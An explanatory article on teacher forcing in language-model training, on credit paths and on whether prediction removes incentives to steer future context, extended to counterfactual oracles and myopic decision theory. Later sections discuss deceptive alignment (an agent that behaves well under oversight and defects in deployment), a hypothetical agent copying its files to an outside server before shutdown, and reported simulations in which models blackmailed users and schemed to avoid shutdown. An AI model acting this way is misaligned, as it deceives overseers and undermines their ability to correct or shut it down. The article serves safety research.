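# Teacher Forcing and Whether Language Models Have an Incentive to Steer Their Own Future Context

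## How does teacher forcing work, and how does generation differ from it?

Teacher forcing is the standard method for training language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model predicts each word of an existing text from the words that actually came before it. A wrong prediction doesn't affect later predictions in that text, because the model's predictions are not added to its input. When people use the trained model to write, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

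The difference matters for AI safety because a system that can influence its own future inputs might learn to do so. Some words lead to text that is easier to predict, so a model scored on its predictions could in principle do better by steering the text towards easier passages. A *steering incentive* is a reward in training for choosing an output because of its effect on the model's later inputs. Teacher forcing seems to create no such incentive, since the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. How much safety this provides depends on what the training objective rewards and on what the trained model does, which are separate questions.

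### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while words in other languages are often split into more pieces. The tokens a model bases a prediction on are its *context*. Given a context, the model outputs each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and a toy model with a vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

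Multiplying such predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution (Chen, 2026, *How Generative Models Generate*). Predicting one token at a time therefore loses nothing in principle, because a model with every next-token probability right would also have the probability of every text right.

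Training usually measures how bad a prediction was by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The toy model's loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, if the next word is "all", and 1.90 nats if it is "your". A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that gave it a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of 4.61. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log losses at each position add up to the log loss on the whole text, and lowering that total is the same as raising the probability the model assigns to the text.

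*Entropy* is a close relative. It is the average log loss a model expects on text drawn from its own distribution, and so a measure of its uncertainty. For the four words above, weighting each word's loss by its probability gives

0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 ≈ 1.21 nats.

Entropy would be 1.39 nats if four words were equally likely and zero if the model were completely certain. It depends only on the model's probabilities, so we can compute it before we know the next token. Log loss also depends on which token occurred.

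The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch of text.

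### One sentence, position by position

Jurafsky and Martin explain training through a guessing game that Claude Shannon used around 1950 to measure how predictable English is. One player picks a passage, and the other guesses it letter by letter from left to right. After a wrong guess, the first player reveals the right letter, and the guesser continues from the correct text. In one of Shannon's examples, the guesser got "THE", missed the "R" and both "O"s of "ROOM", and then got the "M". The earlier misses didn't make the "M" harder to guess, because by then the guesser had the correct text, "THE ROO".

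Suppose the training text contains the sentence "So long and thanks for your help", and each word is a single token. The probabilities in the fifth row below come from the textbook's toy model, and the rest are made up for illustration.

| Input | Likeliest next token, according to the model | True next token | Probability of the true token | Log loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| So | far | long | 0.05 | 3.00 |
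| So long | as | and | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| So long and | thanks | thanks | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| So long and thanks | for | for | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| So long and thanks for | all | your | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| So long and thanks for your | help | help | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The six losses sum to 9.02 nats, an average of 1.50 per token. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 0.00012, and the negative logarithm of that is again 9.02.

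The model's most probable token was wrong in the first, second and fifth rows, and none of those wrong tokens appears in a later input. After "So", the most probable token was "far", but the second row begins "So long". In the fifth row it was "all", but the sixth row has "your". Jurafsky and Martin describe this step the same way, saying that the trainer ignores what the model predicted and supplies the correct sequence. The model doesn't even have to pick a token during training. It outputs a list of probabilities, and the loss uses only the probability of the correct token.

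A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per token. With log loss, gradient descent pushes each score by the target (1 for the word that came next, 0 for any other) minus the model's probability. In the fifth row, it pushes the score for "your" up by 0.85 (1 minus 0.15) and the scores for "all", "the" and "that" down by 0.44, 0.33 and 0.08. These numbers depend only on the probabilities at this position and the word that came next, not on what might have followed "So long and thanks for all".

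*Teacher forcing* means training a sequence model to predict each token from the true preceding tokens instead of its own earlier outputs. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) formally defines the training objective as finding the weights that maximise the expected sum of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where p is a prompt, r is the true response, and the expectation is over prompt-response pairs from the data. Both the response token being predicted and the response tokens before it come from the data.

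### Why training can handle every position at once

During training, a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can process all the rows of the table at once. The whole sentence exists before training starts, so all six inputs are available and computing one row doesn't require the result of the row above. The training program feeds in the full sequence, and one pass through the network produces all six sets of probabilities.

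A transformer's attention mechanism lets the computation at one position use information from other positions. The whole sentence is in memory during training, so without a restriction, the computation at "for" could copy the next word, "your", instead of predicting it. The loss would fall to nearly zero, and the model would learn nothing about English. *Causal masking* prevents this by blocking attention to later positions, so the prediction made at "for" can use only "So long and thanks for".

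*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), a paper on methods for changing single facts in a trained model, explains that when the model is given the true answer, it predicts all the answer tokens in a single forward pass, and no prediction depends on an earlier one. Even if the model had put 0.99 on "all" in the fifth row instead of 0.44, the sixth input would still have been "So long and thanks for your".

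### What happens in generation

When a model generates text, there is no true next token to supply. In *autoregressive generation*, the model produces one token at a time, and each token it samples is added to the input for the next. Given "So long and thanks for", the toy model samples the next word according to its probabilities and picks "all" 44% of the time. If it picks "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the textbook's probabilities for the next word are "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. If it had picked "your" instead of "all", the context would be different and the model would give different probabilities.

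The new distribution is also less uncertain, with an entropy of 0.71 nats compared with 1.21 one word earlier. So in generation, the choice of a token can affect how predictable the next one is, which could not happen in the table.

Generation is also slower per token, because the model cannot compute the seventh word until it has the sixth. Operators often don't sample from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A common adjustment, *temperature*, divides the raw scores by a constant before the model turns them into probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, so the generated text is more predictable than it would be without the adjustment.

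The distinction would matter less for a perfect predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that, by the chain rule, if every next-token probability matched the true one, sampling token by token at temperature 1 would be equivalent to drawing a text from the original source. Real models don't match these probabilities exactly, and once a model generates something a human author would not have written, it is continuing a kind of text that may not have appeared in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training on true text and generating from the model's own output *exposure bias*.

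Bachmann and Nagarajan mainly object to using the name "next-token prediction" for both teacher forcing and generation. In their experiment, they drew graphs in which several paths lead out from a central start node and only one ends at a given goal, and trained models to write out the right path node by node. The hard part is choosing the correct branch at the first step. But under teacher forcing, every later prediction has the correct first step in its input, so the model need only look up which node comes next in the list of connections it was given. Transformers and Mamba, a rival architecture, learned to look up the next node but not to choose the branch. When they had to generate the whole path themselves, they failed even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. The task is small and artificial, so it is weak evidence about ordinary text, but it does show that a model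 can predict well from true prefixes and still fail to produce a correct whole answer.

### Where the method came from

Teacher forcing predates the transformer by almost thirty years. The name comes from Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds some of its results back into itself. In a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, Williams and Zipser define the technique as replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in later computation, and they remark that people already used it often.

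*Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, a survey by Pearlmutter (1990), describes teacher forcing as "jamming the desired output values into units as the network runs". The trainer has to measure the error before replacing the outputs, because afterwards it would be zero. The survey cites Williams and Zipser's report that the technique radically reduced training time, but adds that others had difficulty with it on networks with more hidden units. It also discusses an earlier design by Michael Jordan, in which the only feedback ran from the network's outputs to its inputs. Pearlmutter observes that forcing the outputs of such a network leaves no real recurrent path, so the trainer need only trace errors back through a single time step. A language model's sampled tokens also return as inputs, so teacher forcing removes the same feedback path.

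The other practical motive was stability. Early in training, a network's outputs are close to noise, and if it had to learn from them, it would spend a long time on inputs that contain almost no information about the data. Transformers added another motive, parallel training. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), on models that generate video piece by piece, still recommends teacher forcing as stable and easy to run in parallel, but notes that it gives a model little exposure to the histories it will itself produce. Since developers use teacher forcing for these practical reasons, any removal of an incentive to steer is a by-product, and we shouldn't expect them to preserve it when a faster or more capable method is available. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) already sorts the alternatives into five families, including models that predict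 several tokens at once and diffusion models, which refine a whole stretch of text in parallel.

### Base models, fine-tuning and three tests

The first stage in making a modern language model is pretraining, which uses teacher forcing on huge collections of text and produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts the base model to some use. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of fine-tuning. In the first, instruction tuning, the model learns from prepared examples of requests and good responses, still by predicting the next token. In preference alignment, it learns to favour responses that people, or another model, chose over ones they rejected. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it works on problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for getting them right.

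This kind of reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, which means that the model trains on sequences generated by its current version. It therefore no longer receives the true prefix.

The argument from teacher forcing is strongest for a base model that was trained only on human writing and has not yet generated any text. Three other situations test the argument. First, during generation, the model's outputs do become its inputs, although its weights no longer change. Second, text written by models ends up on the web and in training sets, so a model's outputs can affect what a later model, or a later version of the same one, has to predict. Third, in fine-tuning, and especially in on-policy training, a reward for a finished answer can reinforce the early tokens that led to it.

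## Why does pretraining never reward a model for changing what it reads next?

Gradient descent can reward a behaviour only through its effect on the loss. Under teacher forcing, a model's output at one position does not affect the loss at later positions. A short calculation makes this precise and shows what an objective must contain to create an incentive to steer.

### The gradient when the text is given

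Write θ for the model's weights and cₜ for the context at position t, which is the tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁. The log loss on a training text is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | cₜ)

where Σₜ means a sum over all positions and the probabilities p depend on θ. Training uses the gradient of this loss, written ∇L, which lists its derivative with respect to every weight:

∇L(θ) = −Σₜ ∇log p(xₜ | cₜ)

Each context cₜ is a piece of the training text, so it stays the same whatever the weights θ are. The gradient has one term per position, and each term concerns only how the weights affect the probability of a given token in a given context. Averaging over a whole dataset doesn't change this, since the frequency of each text doesn't depend on θ either. Training on a fixed dataset therefore gives no reward for influencing future data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,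 2026) bases its design for a safe predictor on this condition.

All positions in a sequence share one set of weights. In the sentence "So long and thanks for your help", a training step that improves the prediction of "your" may therefore also improve or worsen the prediction of "help". It can do so only by changing how the network processes "So long and thanks for your", not by replacing those words with ones that make "help" easier to predict.

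### The extra term when the model writes the text

Now suppose that the model generates the text itself and receives some loss ℓₜ for each token, perhaps from another model that rates its writing. The expected total loss is

J(θ) = Σₓ p(x) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

where the sum runs over every text x that the model could write. The weights now affect the loss in a new way, because they determine how often each text occurs. To differentiate p(x), we can use the identity ∇p(x) = p(x) × ∇log p(x), which follows from the derivative of a logarithm. The chain rule of probability then splits log p(x) into a sum over tokens. If the losses don't themselves contain θ, the result is

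∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log p(xₜ | cₜ) × (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ) ]

where E means the average over texts that the model writes. Losses from before position t have dropped out. They are already settled when the model samples token t, and since the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero across them.

The part of this formula that multiplies ∇log p(xₜ | cₜ) by the later losses, ℓₜ₊₁ to ℓₙ, is the *credit path*. A credit path is the term in a training gradient that makes an earlier output more or less likely depending on what followed from it. If low losses tend to follow a token, gradient descent makes that token more likely, even if its own loss was high. This term gives the model an incentive to steer its future context, and the teacher-forcing gradient has no such term.

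Statisticians call ∇log p the score function, and reinforcement learning researchers call the method REINFORCE. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, proved a general version for any computation that mixes random sampling with deterministic functions. Their gradient has two parts. The first part covers each sampled variable whose probabilities depend on the weights, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the sum of all costs downstream of it. The second part is the gradient of the costs through differentiable functions, which ordinary backpropagation computes. Teacher forcing samples nothing from the model, so the first part is zero and backpropagation gives the whole gradient.

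Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write out the same split for language models in *GR-OPD*. They study *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model generates text and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to that text. (This teacher is a second network, unrelated to the "teacher" in "teacher forcing".) Their gradient consists of "local action matching", which compares student and teacher on the current token, and "future state-visitation credit", which is the credit path.

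A common version of this training keeps only the local part. It samples a text from the student, then treats every context in that text as if it had been given. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, on average, this shortcut gives the right direction for improving each token in its existing context, but generally the wrong direction for the whole sequence, because it omits the later terms. Training on the model's own samples therefore creates an incentive to steer within the text only if the update also carries later losses back to earlier choices.

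### A rare symbol and fifty a's

Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment, who ran early tests for this kind of steering, suggested a case where it would be unusually useful. In their example, the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times, and the token "~!@" follows it once, before a long run of the letter a. A model that steered toward predictable text could write "~!@" after "this", which would make the rest very easy to predict.

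Suppose the run is fifty a's long, the loss on each a is almost zero, and the loss on a token of ordinary English averages 3 nats. The loss on the symbol itself is the natural logarithm of 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

| | The symbol comes after "this" | An ordinary word comes after "this" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency in the data | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Loss on that token | 9.2 nats | about 3 nats |
| Loss on the tokens after it | about 0 | about 147 nats |
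| Total | about 9.2 nats | about 150 nats |

An objective could have the model write the continuation and score it only by how likely it is under the data. A rare symbol that makes the text after it easy to predict would have a loss of 9.2 nats, against 3 for an ordinary word. If only that loss counted, gradient descent would make the symbol rarer. If the later losses also counted, the total would be 9.2 nats with the symbol and 150 without it, so gradient descent would make the symbol more common.

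The average push on the symbol's raw score is the symbol's probability multiplied by the gap between the average total loss and the symbol's total loss. When the model writes the symbol at its true frequency of 0.0001, the gap is 141 nats, but the push is only about 0.014 because the model rarely writes the symbol. Once the symbol's probability reaches one half, the average total loss is about 80 nats and the push is about 35. Training would start slowly and end with a model that nearly always writes "~!@" after "this".

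The text with the a's appears in only 1 in 10,000 cases, but it is still far more likely than any particular ordinary continuation. At 3 nats per token, an ordinary continuation of fifty tokens has a probability of around e⁻¹⁵⁰, and such continuations make up 99.99% of cases only because there are so many of them. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) makes the general point that a model scored only in this way does best by always producing the single likeliest output.

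Under teacher forcing, by contrast, favoring the symbol increases the model's loss. Suppose the model raises the symbol's probability to one half and shrinks every other word's probability in proportion. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the text continues with an ordinary word, which now has half its former probability, so the loss on that word rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the remaining case, the loss on the symbol falls by 8.5 nats, but that is less than 0.001 nats when averaged over all 10,000 cases. The net effect is an increase of about 0.69 nats per appearance of "this". The loss on later tokens is still about 3 nats each after an ordinary word and almost nothing after the symbol, because the text was already there, so the model gains nothing from the easy text.

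The update rule from the previous section, target minus probability, gives the same answer. When the symbol's probability is one half, the average push on its score is 0.0001 − 0.5, or about −0.5. The push reaches zero when the probability returns to 0.0001, the symbol's true frequency. By contrast, the objective with a credit path pushed the same score up by 35.

### Does it matter that training scores the whole text?

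Pretraining lowers the sum of the losses over a text, so it might seem that a model could reduce the total by accepting a worse prediction now in return for better ones later.

The standard reply is that log loss is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss only by giving the true probabilities. This applies to whole texts as well as single tokens, so the best a model can do over whole texts is to give every possible text its true probability. By the chain rule, those probabilities imply the true next-token probabilities, which are also optimal when predicting one token at a time. Minimizing the total loss therefore gives the model no reason to distort any single prediction.

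Huszár writes out the case of a text with two tokens. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the extra log loss from predicting with Q when the truth is P, and it is zero only if the two match. The model's extra loss on the text is

KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + Σ_z P₁(z) × KL(P₂ given z ‖ Q₂ given z)

where P₁ and Q₁ are the probabilities of the first token, z is a possible first token, and P₂ and Q₂ are the probabilities of the second token after it. Each first token z has the weight P₁(z), its frequency in the data. A steering model would need to move weight towards first tokens that make the second one easy, but Q₁ doesn't appear in the weights.

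Huszár criticized *scheduled sampling*, a training method that sometimes replaces a true token in the context with one that the model sampled, but still checks the next prediction against the original text. In the example sentence, the context might become "So long and thanks for all" when the correct next word is still "help". The weights in the second term then come partly from Q₁, and the correct word no longer follows from the context. If the method always substitutes the model's own token, the best strategy is to ignore the context and predict whatever is common at that position in a sentence. The objective is no longer proper, but ignoring the context is different from steering it.

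A proper objective can still leave a steering incentive, however. Huszár shows that rewarding the model for entropy as well as likelihood repairs the objective in the rare-symbol example. The variety of ordinary English then offsets its 150-nat log loss, and the best distribution is once again the true one. The repaired objective is the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), which averages over the model's own texts. It has the same optimum as teacher forcing, but its gradient still contains the credit path.

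In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) find that whole-sequence training in on-policy distillation favours tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher. They call this a "future agreement bias". They prove that the gradient at each position is the one the student would get from a distorted teacher. The distorted teacher's probability for each token is the real teacher's probability multiplied by e⁻ᵈ, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where d is the disagreement between student and real teacher over everything that follows the token.

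Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the student's later predictions are 5 nats away from the teacher's after A but match them exactly after B. The distorted teacher then gives B a probability of 0.94. Even a student that already has the right probabilities for A and B would shift towards B, because its later predictions match the teacher's there. Training one token at a time on the same samples avoids this bias. The bias would also vanish if the student matched the teacher everywhere, since every d would then be zero, but real models don't reach that point.

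Sometimes the dependence on later text remains even at the optimum. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a student that learns from several teachers who disagree in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*. If the student learns from texts that the teachers wrote, its best next-token probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Each teacher's weight depends on how likely that teacher was to have written the text so far, and not on what comes later. We can read this as a description of pretraining, with the many authors of the web as the teachers. If the student instead minimises reverse KL on its own samples, the best probability for a token also includes a factor for all the continuations that could follow it.

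The example has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and two teachers. One teacher, an expert with a weight of 0.9, assigns the correct first token, *a*, a probability of 0.99. The expert is nearly certain of every later token after *a*, but gives both tokens equal probability after *b*. The other teacher always gives both tokens equal probability. A student that learns from given text assigns *a* a probability of 0.94, however long the text is. With reverse KL, the formula gives *a* a probability of 0.98 for a text of one token and 0.85 for forty tokens, and the student prefers *b*, the wrong first token, once the text reaches 68 tokens.

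The incentive here is to choose the *less* predictable continuation, because the factor grows when the expert's probability is spread more evenly over what could follow, whereas in the rare-symbol example the incentive was to choose the more predictable one. A credit path therefore makes earlier choices depend on later scores, but the scores determine whether the model moves towards more or less predictable text. Teacher forcing doesn't create an incentive in either direction.

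### A toy model with a shared encoder

The proper-scoring argument assumes that a model can reach the true probabilities. Real networks have limited capacity and use the same internal computation for many predictions, so steering might enter through the shared parts. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on decision theory, proposed a toy model that distinguishes the possibilities.

The data consist of triples (x, z₁, z₂), where we can think of x as a context and z₁ and z₂ as the next two tokens. An encoder f turns x into an internal representation. One prediction head, g₁, predicts z₁ from the representation. A second head, g₂, predicts z₂ from the representation and the *true* z₁. Training adjusts g₁ to lower the loss on z₁, g₂ to lower the loss on z₂, and f to lower both.

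Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. Predicting z₁ = 0 more often would not make z₂ easier to predict, because g₂ receives the true z₁ regardless of what g₁ predicts. Training therefore only pushes g₁ to predict z₁ correctly.

Oesterheld also asks whether g₁ might learn to pass helpful information forward. Let x be 10, z₁ the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89. Suppose g₁ can compute Fibonacci numbers but g₂ is too small to do so. Then g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, and g₂ could add 34 to 55. But the decimals would make g₁'s own prediction slightly wrong, and g₂ would never receive them during training, because its input is the true value, 55. Even if g₂ did receive g₁'s output, the update to g₁ would leave out the loss on z₂, so training would not reinforce the hidden message.

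By contrast, both losses adjust the encoder, f. If f is small, training may sacrifice some accuracy on z₁ to gain more on z₂. Similarly, in a transformer, later losses shape the internal activations at earlier positions through attention. But training still doesn't push f to alter g₁'s *output* for the sake of z₂, because that output isn't used to predict z₂. Oesterheld points out that, for f, this result depends on using the true z₁ in training. If training instead fed g₁'s output into g₂ and let gradients flow back through it, f could learn to make g₁ produce whatever helped g₂.

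### Three senses of "myopic"

AI safety researchers have often described language models as *myopic*, meaning short-sighted, and hoped that myopia would make the models safer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a July 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers have used the word for three separate properties.

*Cognitive myopia* means not thinking about the future at all. Pretraining discourages it, because thinking ahead often improves the current prediction. In the post's chess example, predicting a strong player's next move involves working out how the opponent could reply. Similarly, a model chooses better between "a" and "an" if it has some idea of the noun. In Oesterheld's toy model, g₁ will learn to anticipate z₂ whenever that helps it predict z₁.

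A model with *value myopia* would give no weight to the accuracy of later predictions. Transformer training doesn't produce this either, for the same reason that applied to the encoder f. When capacity is limited, the network may use some of it to prepare for a hard token further on, making its current prediction slightly less accurate. With unlimited capacity, the network wouldn't face this trade-off, and the proper-scoring argument would hold without qualification.

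*Consequence-blindness* means choosing outputs without regard to their effects on the future. It is the only one of the three properties that follows from teacher forcing, and it applies to the training objective. A model can plan a whole sentence to predict its first word, and can store information to help predict its last, but the loss never favours a word for making the rest of the sentence easier to predict. The post bases its claim on the training data being causally independent of the model's actions, and adds that a myopic training goal doesn't guarantee a myopic model.

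## What would a predictor without that incentive be safe from?

If a model trained by teacher forcing turned out to be consequence-blind, several of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers would lose their usual explanation.

That explanation starts from the idea that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any final goal, so a system that chooses actions for their effects has a reason to pursue them. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

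Suppose a system rates each possible output o by s(o) + v(o), where s(o) measures how well the output fits the context and v(o) is the value of everything the output causes. A consequence-blind system uses s(o) alone. It doesn't rate an output higher for getting the system more computers, because the benefit of having them is counted only in v(o). The same is true of resisting shutdown, which is useful only because of what the system does afterwards, and of manipulating a reader, which is useful because of what the reader does next.

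In *deceptive alignment*, a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will release it, then pursues those aims. The model gives up something now to gain more later. A system that leaves out v(o) would never do this, so if its aims were bad, they would show at the first opportunity, while the developers could still correct them.

### Counterfactual oracles

The idea is older than today's language models. In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which the oracle is superintelligent, maximises its reward, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward.

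Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the attraction of that answer. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

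where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². An answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. Only the hidden cases affect the choice of o, and in those cases

E[F | hidden, o] = E[F | hidden]

since an answer that nobody sees cannot change F. The best answer is therefore the value F would be expected to have if nobody read the answer.

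Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction became public, investors reacted, and the company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 on its own made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction stayed hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public cases did not, because it still predicted 6 for that company. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

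The design works only under three conditions. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. The answer must be checkable even if no one reads it, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors try the treatment anyway. And if an oracle's answer is hidden, the operators must not then ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

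Pretraining resembles a long series of hidden answers, since the trainer compares each prediction with text that already exists. But Armstrong and O'Rourke could deduce how their oracle would behave when people read its answers only because they had assumed that it maximises reward. Nobody can assume that of a language model, so the analogy applies to its training but doesn't establish how it will behave afterwards. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) similarly argues that blindness to consequences would be ideal for an oracle's safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they induce it. The discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* also left it unclear whether the trick would reduce manipulation in systems that do more than answer questions.

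### Lonely causal decision theory

Another design changes how the system reasons instead of when it gets a reward. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects, which the agent works out from a diagram of what causes what. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, proposes a "lonely" version. Before choosing, an LCDT agent traces every path in the diagram from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and deletes the last arrow in each path. It replaces the deleted influence with a fixed guess about what that other agent or future self will do. It can still reason about the effects of pushing a boulder downhill, but it calculates as if its choice could not affect any of those decisions.

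A small game about deception shows the difference. An agent goes through some training steps, where an overseer checks its actions, and then some deployment steps, where nobody does. It can't tell which kind of step it is in. At each step, it can cooperate and move on, or defect and end the game. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and cooperating to the end earns 0.

With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average. Always defecting earns 1, while defecting with probability 5/8 earns the most, about 1.56, so an agent that plans ahead sometimes cooperates for a chance of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent always defects, because it has deleted the arrow from its action to the overseer. It therefore expects its choice to make no difference in training, and in deployment defecting is best. This is the intended result, because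 the overseer catches the bad behaviour at the first step.

LCDT has considerable drawbacks. An LCDT agent can't usefully ask a person to open a door, because it assumes the request will change nothing. It also has to know which parts of the world are agents. If it modelled a human in purely mechanical detail, with nothing labelled as an agent, there would be no causal arrow to delete, and it could again have a reason to deceive. LCDT also still allows some long-term plans, such as starting a factory that the agent expects its later self to keep running. Hubinger and his co-author thought such agents would be best used to simulate people, a task in which they have little need to influence anyone.

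A commenter on the proposal pointed out that, on the path from an AI's answer to a person's decision, the counterfactual oracle cuts the first link and LCDT cuts the last. Teacher forcing also cuts the first link, but only during training. LCDT is a rule for how the finished system makes decisions, and gradient descent on text doesn't teach a model to follow such a rule.

### Harmful text without a harmful purpose

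Even a truly consequence-blind model could produce any output, because consequence-blindness limits only the reasons for an output, and the same output can have other reasons. For example, a model might give a high rating s(o) to gathering resources for their own sake. The definition doesn't exclude this, though pretraining doesn't obviously encourage it.

Accurate prediction is the more likely route to harm. The web contains a lot of text by people who lie, scheme and want power, and a good predictor of those people writes what they would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a predictor that never steers towards easier text. They write that it would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it were predicting an agent that would. The character in the text is a *simulated agent*, whose behaviour the model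 predicts but whose aims the model need not share. The model gains nothing if the character seizes power, and with a different prompt it would just as readily predict what a police officer would write about the crime.

Suppose a company has connected a base model to its email and file servers. A short program gives the model a log of everything an office agent has done so far, and the model writes the next line. The program carries out that line, adds the result to the log and prompts the model for another. The log now contains an email from the IT department saying it plans to delete the agent at five o'clock and install a replacement.

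| Next line of the log | Probability | Similar text in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the quarterly report | 0.90 | Ordinary office records |
| Ask IT about the handover | 0.07 | Emails from staff who are leaving |
| Copy the agent's files to an outside server | 0.03 | Science fiction and articles about rogue AI |

If text like this continues with the copying 3% of the time, the correct prediction is 0.03, whether or not copying would help the model survive, and gradient descent would push a lower number back up. A model protecting itself should copy more readily when the files are its own than when the log describes another company's agent in the same position. A consequence-blind predictor would assign copying different probabilities in the two cases only if the characters would behave differently.

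The program runs the command either way. Over a hundred such mornings, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Consequence-blindness also removes a possible safeguard, because a model that ignores the effects of its outputs can't reject an output for its terrible effects.

Tests of similar situations have mostly used chat models, which have been fine-tuned. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a set of simulations by Claude's developer, Anthropic, models from several companies tried to blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments at that time. In summer 2026, it ran further simulations on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Anthropic, 2026). All these models had training beyond prediction, so we can't infer from the results how much of the behaviour a pure predictor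 would show.

### How much does the distinction matter?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a base model has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, and that its apparent wish to survive is role-play. But they call the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does "a little moot" once the role-play affects the world. A user tricked into sending money to a real bank account loses it even if the model was only playing a swindler. They worry most about base models that have unrestricted internet access and are prompted to play a character that wants to survive.

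The 2025 blackmail results revived the argument. Hubinger attributed much of the behaviour to the underlying predictor continuing the story it had been given. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this doesn't make the behaviour okay, since the whole point is to avoid it. He also reported that a critic known as nostalgebraist, who had dismissed the original scenarios as absurd, rewrote them to be more realistic and found that Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. In those tests, one line in the instructions about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals seemed to matter a great deal, though another researcher reported that the behaviour persisted without it.

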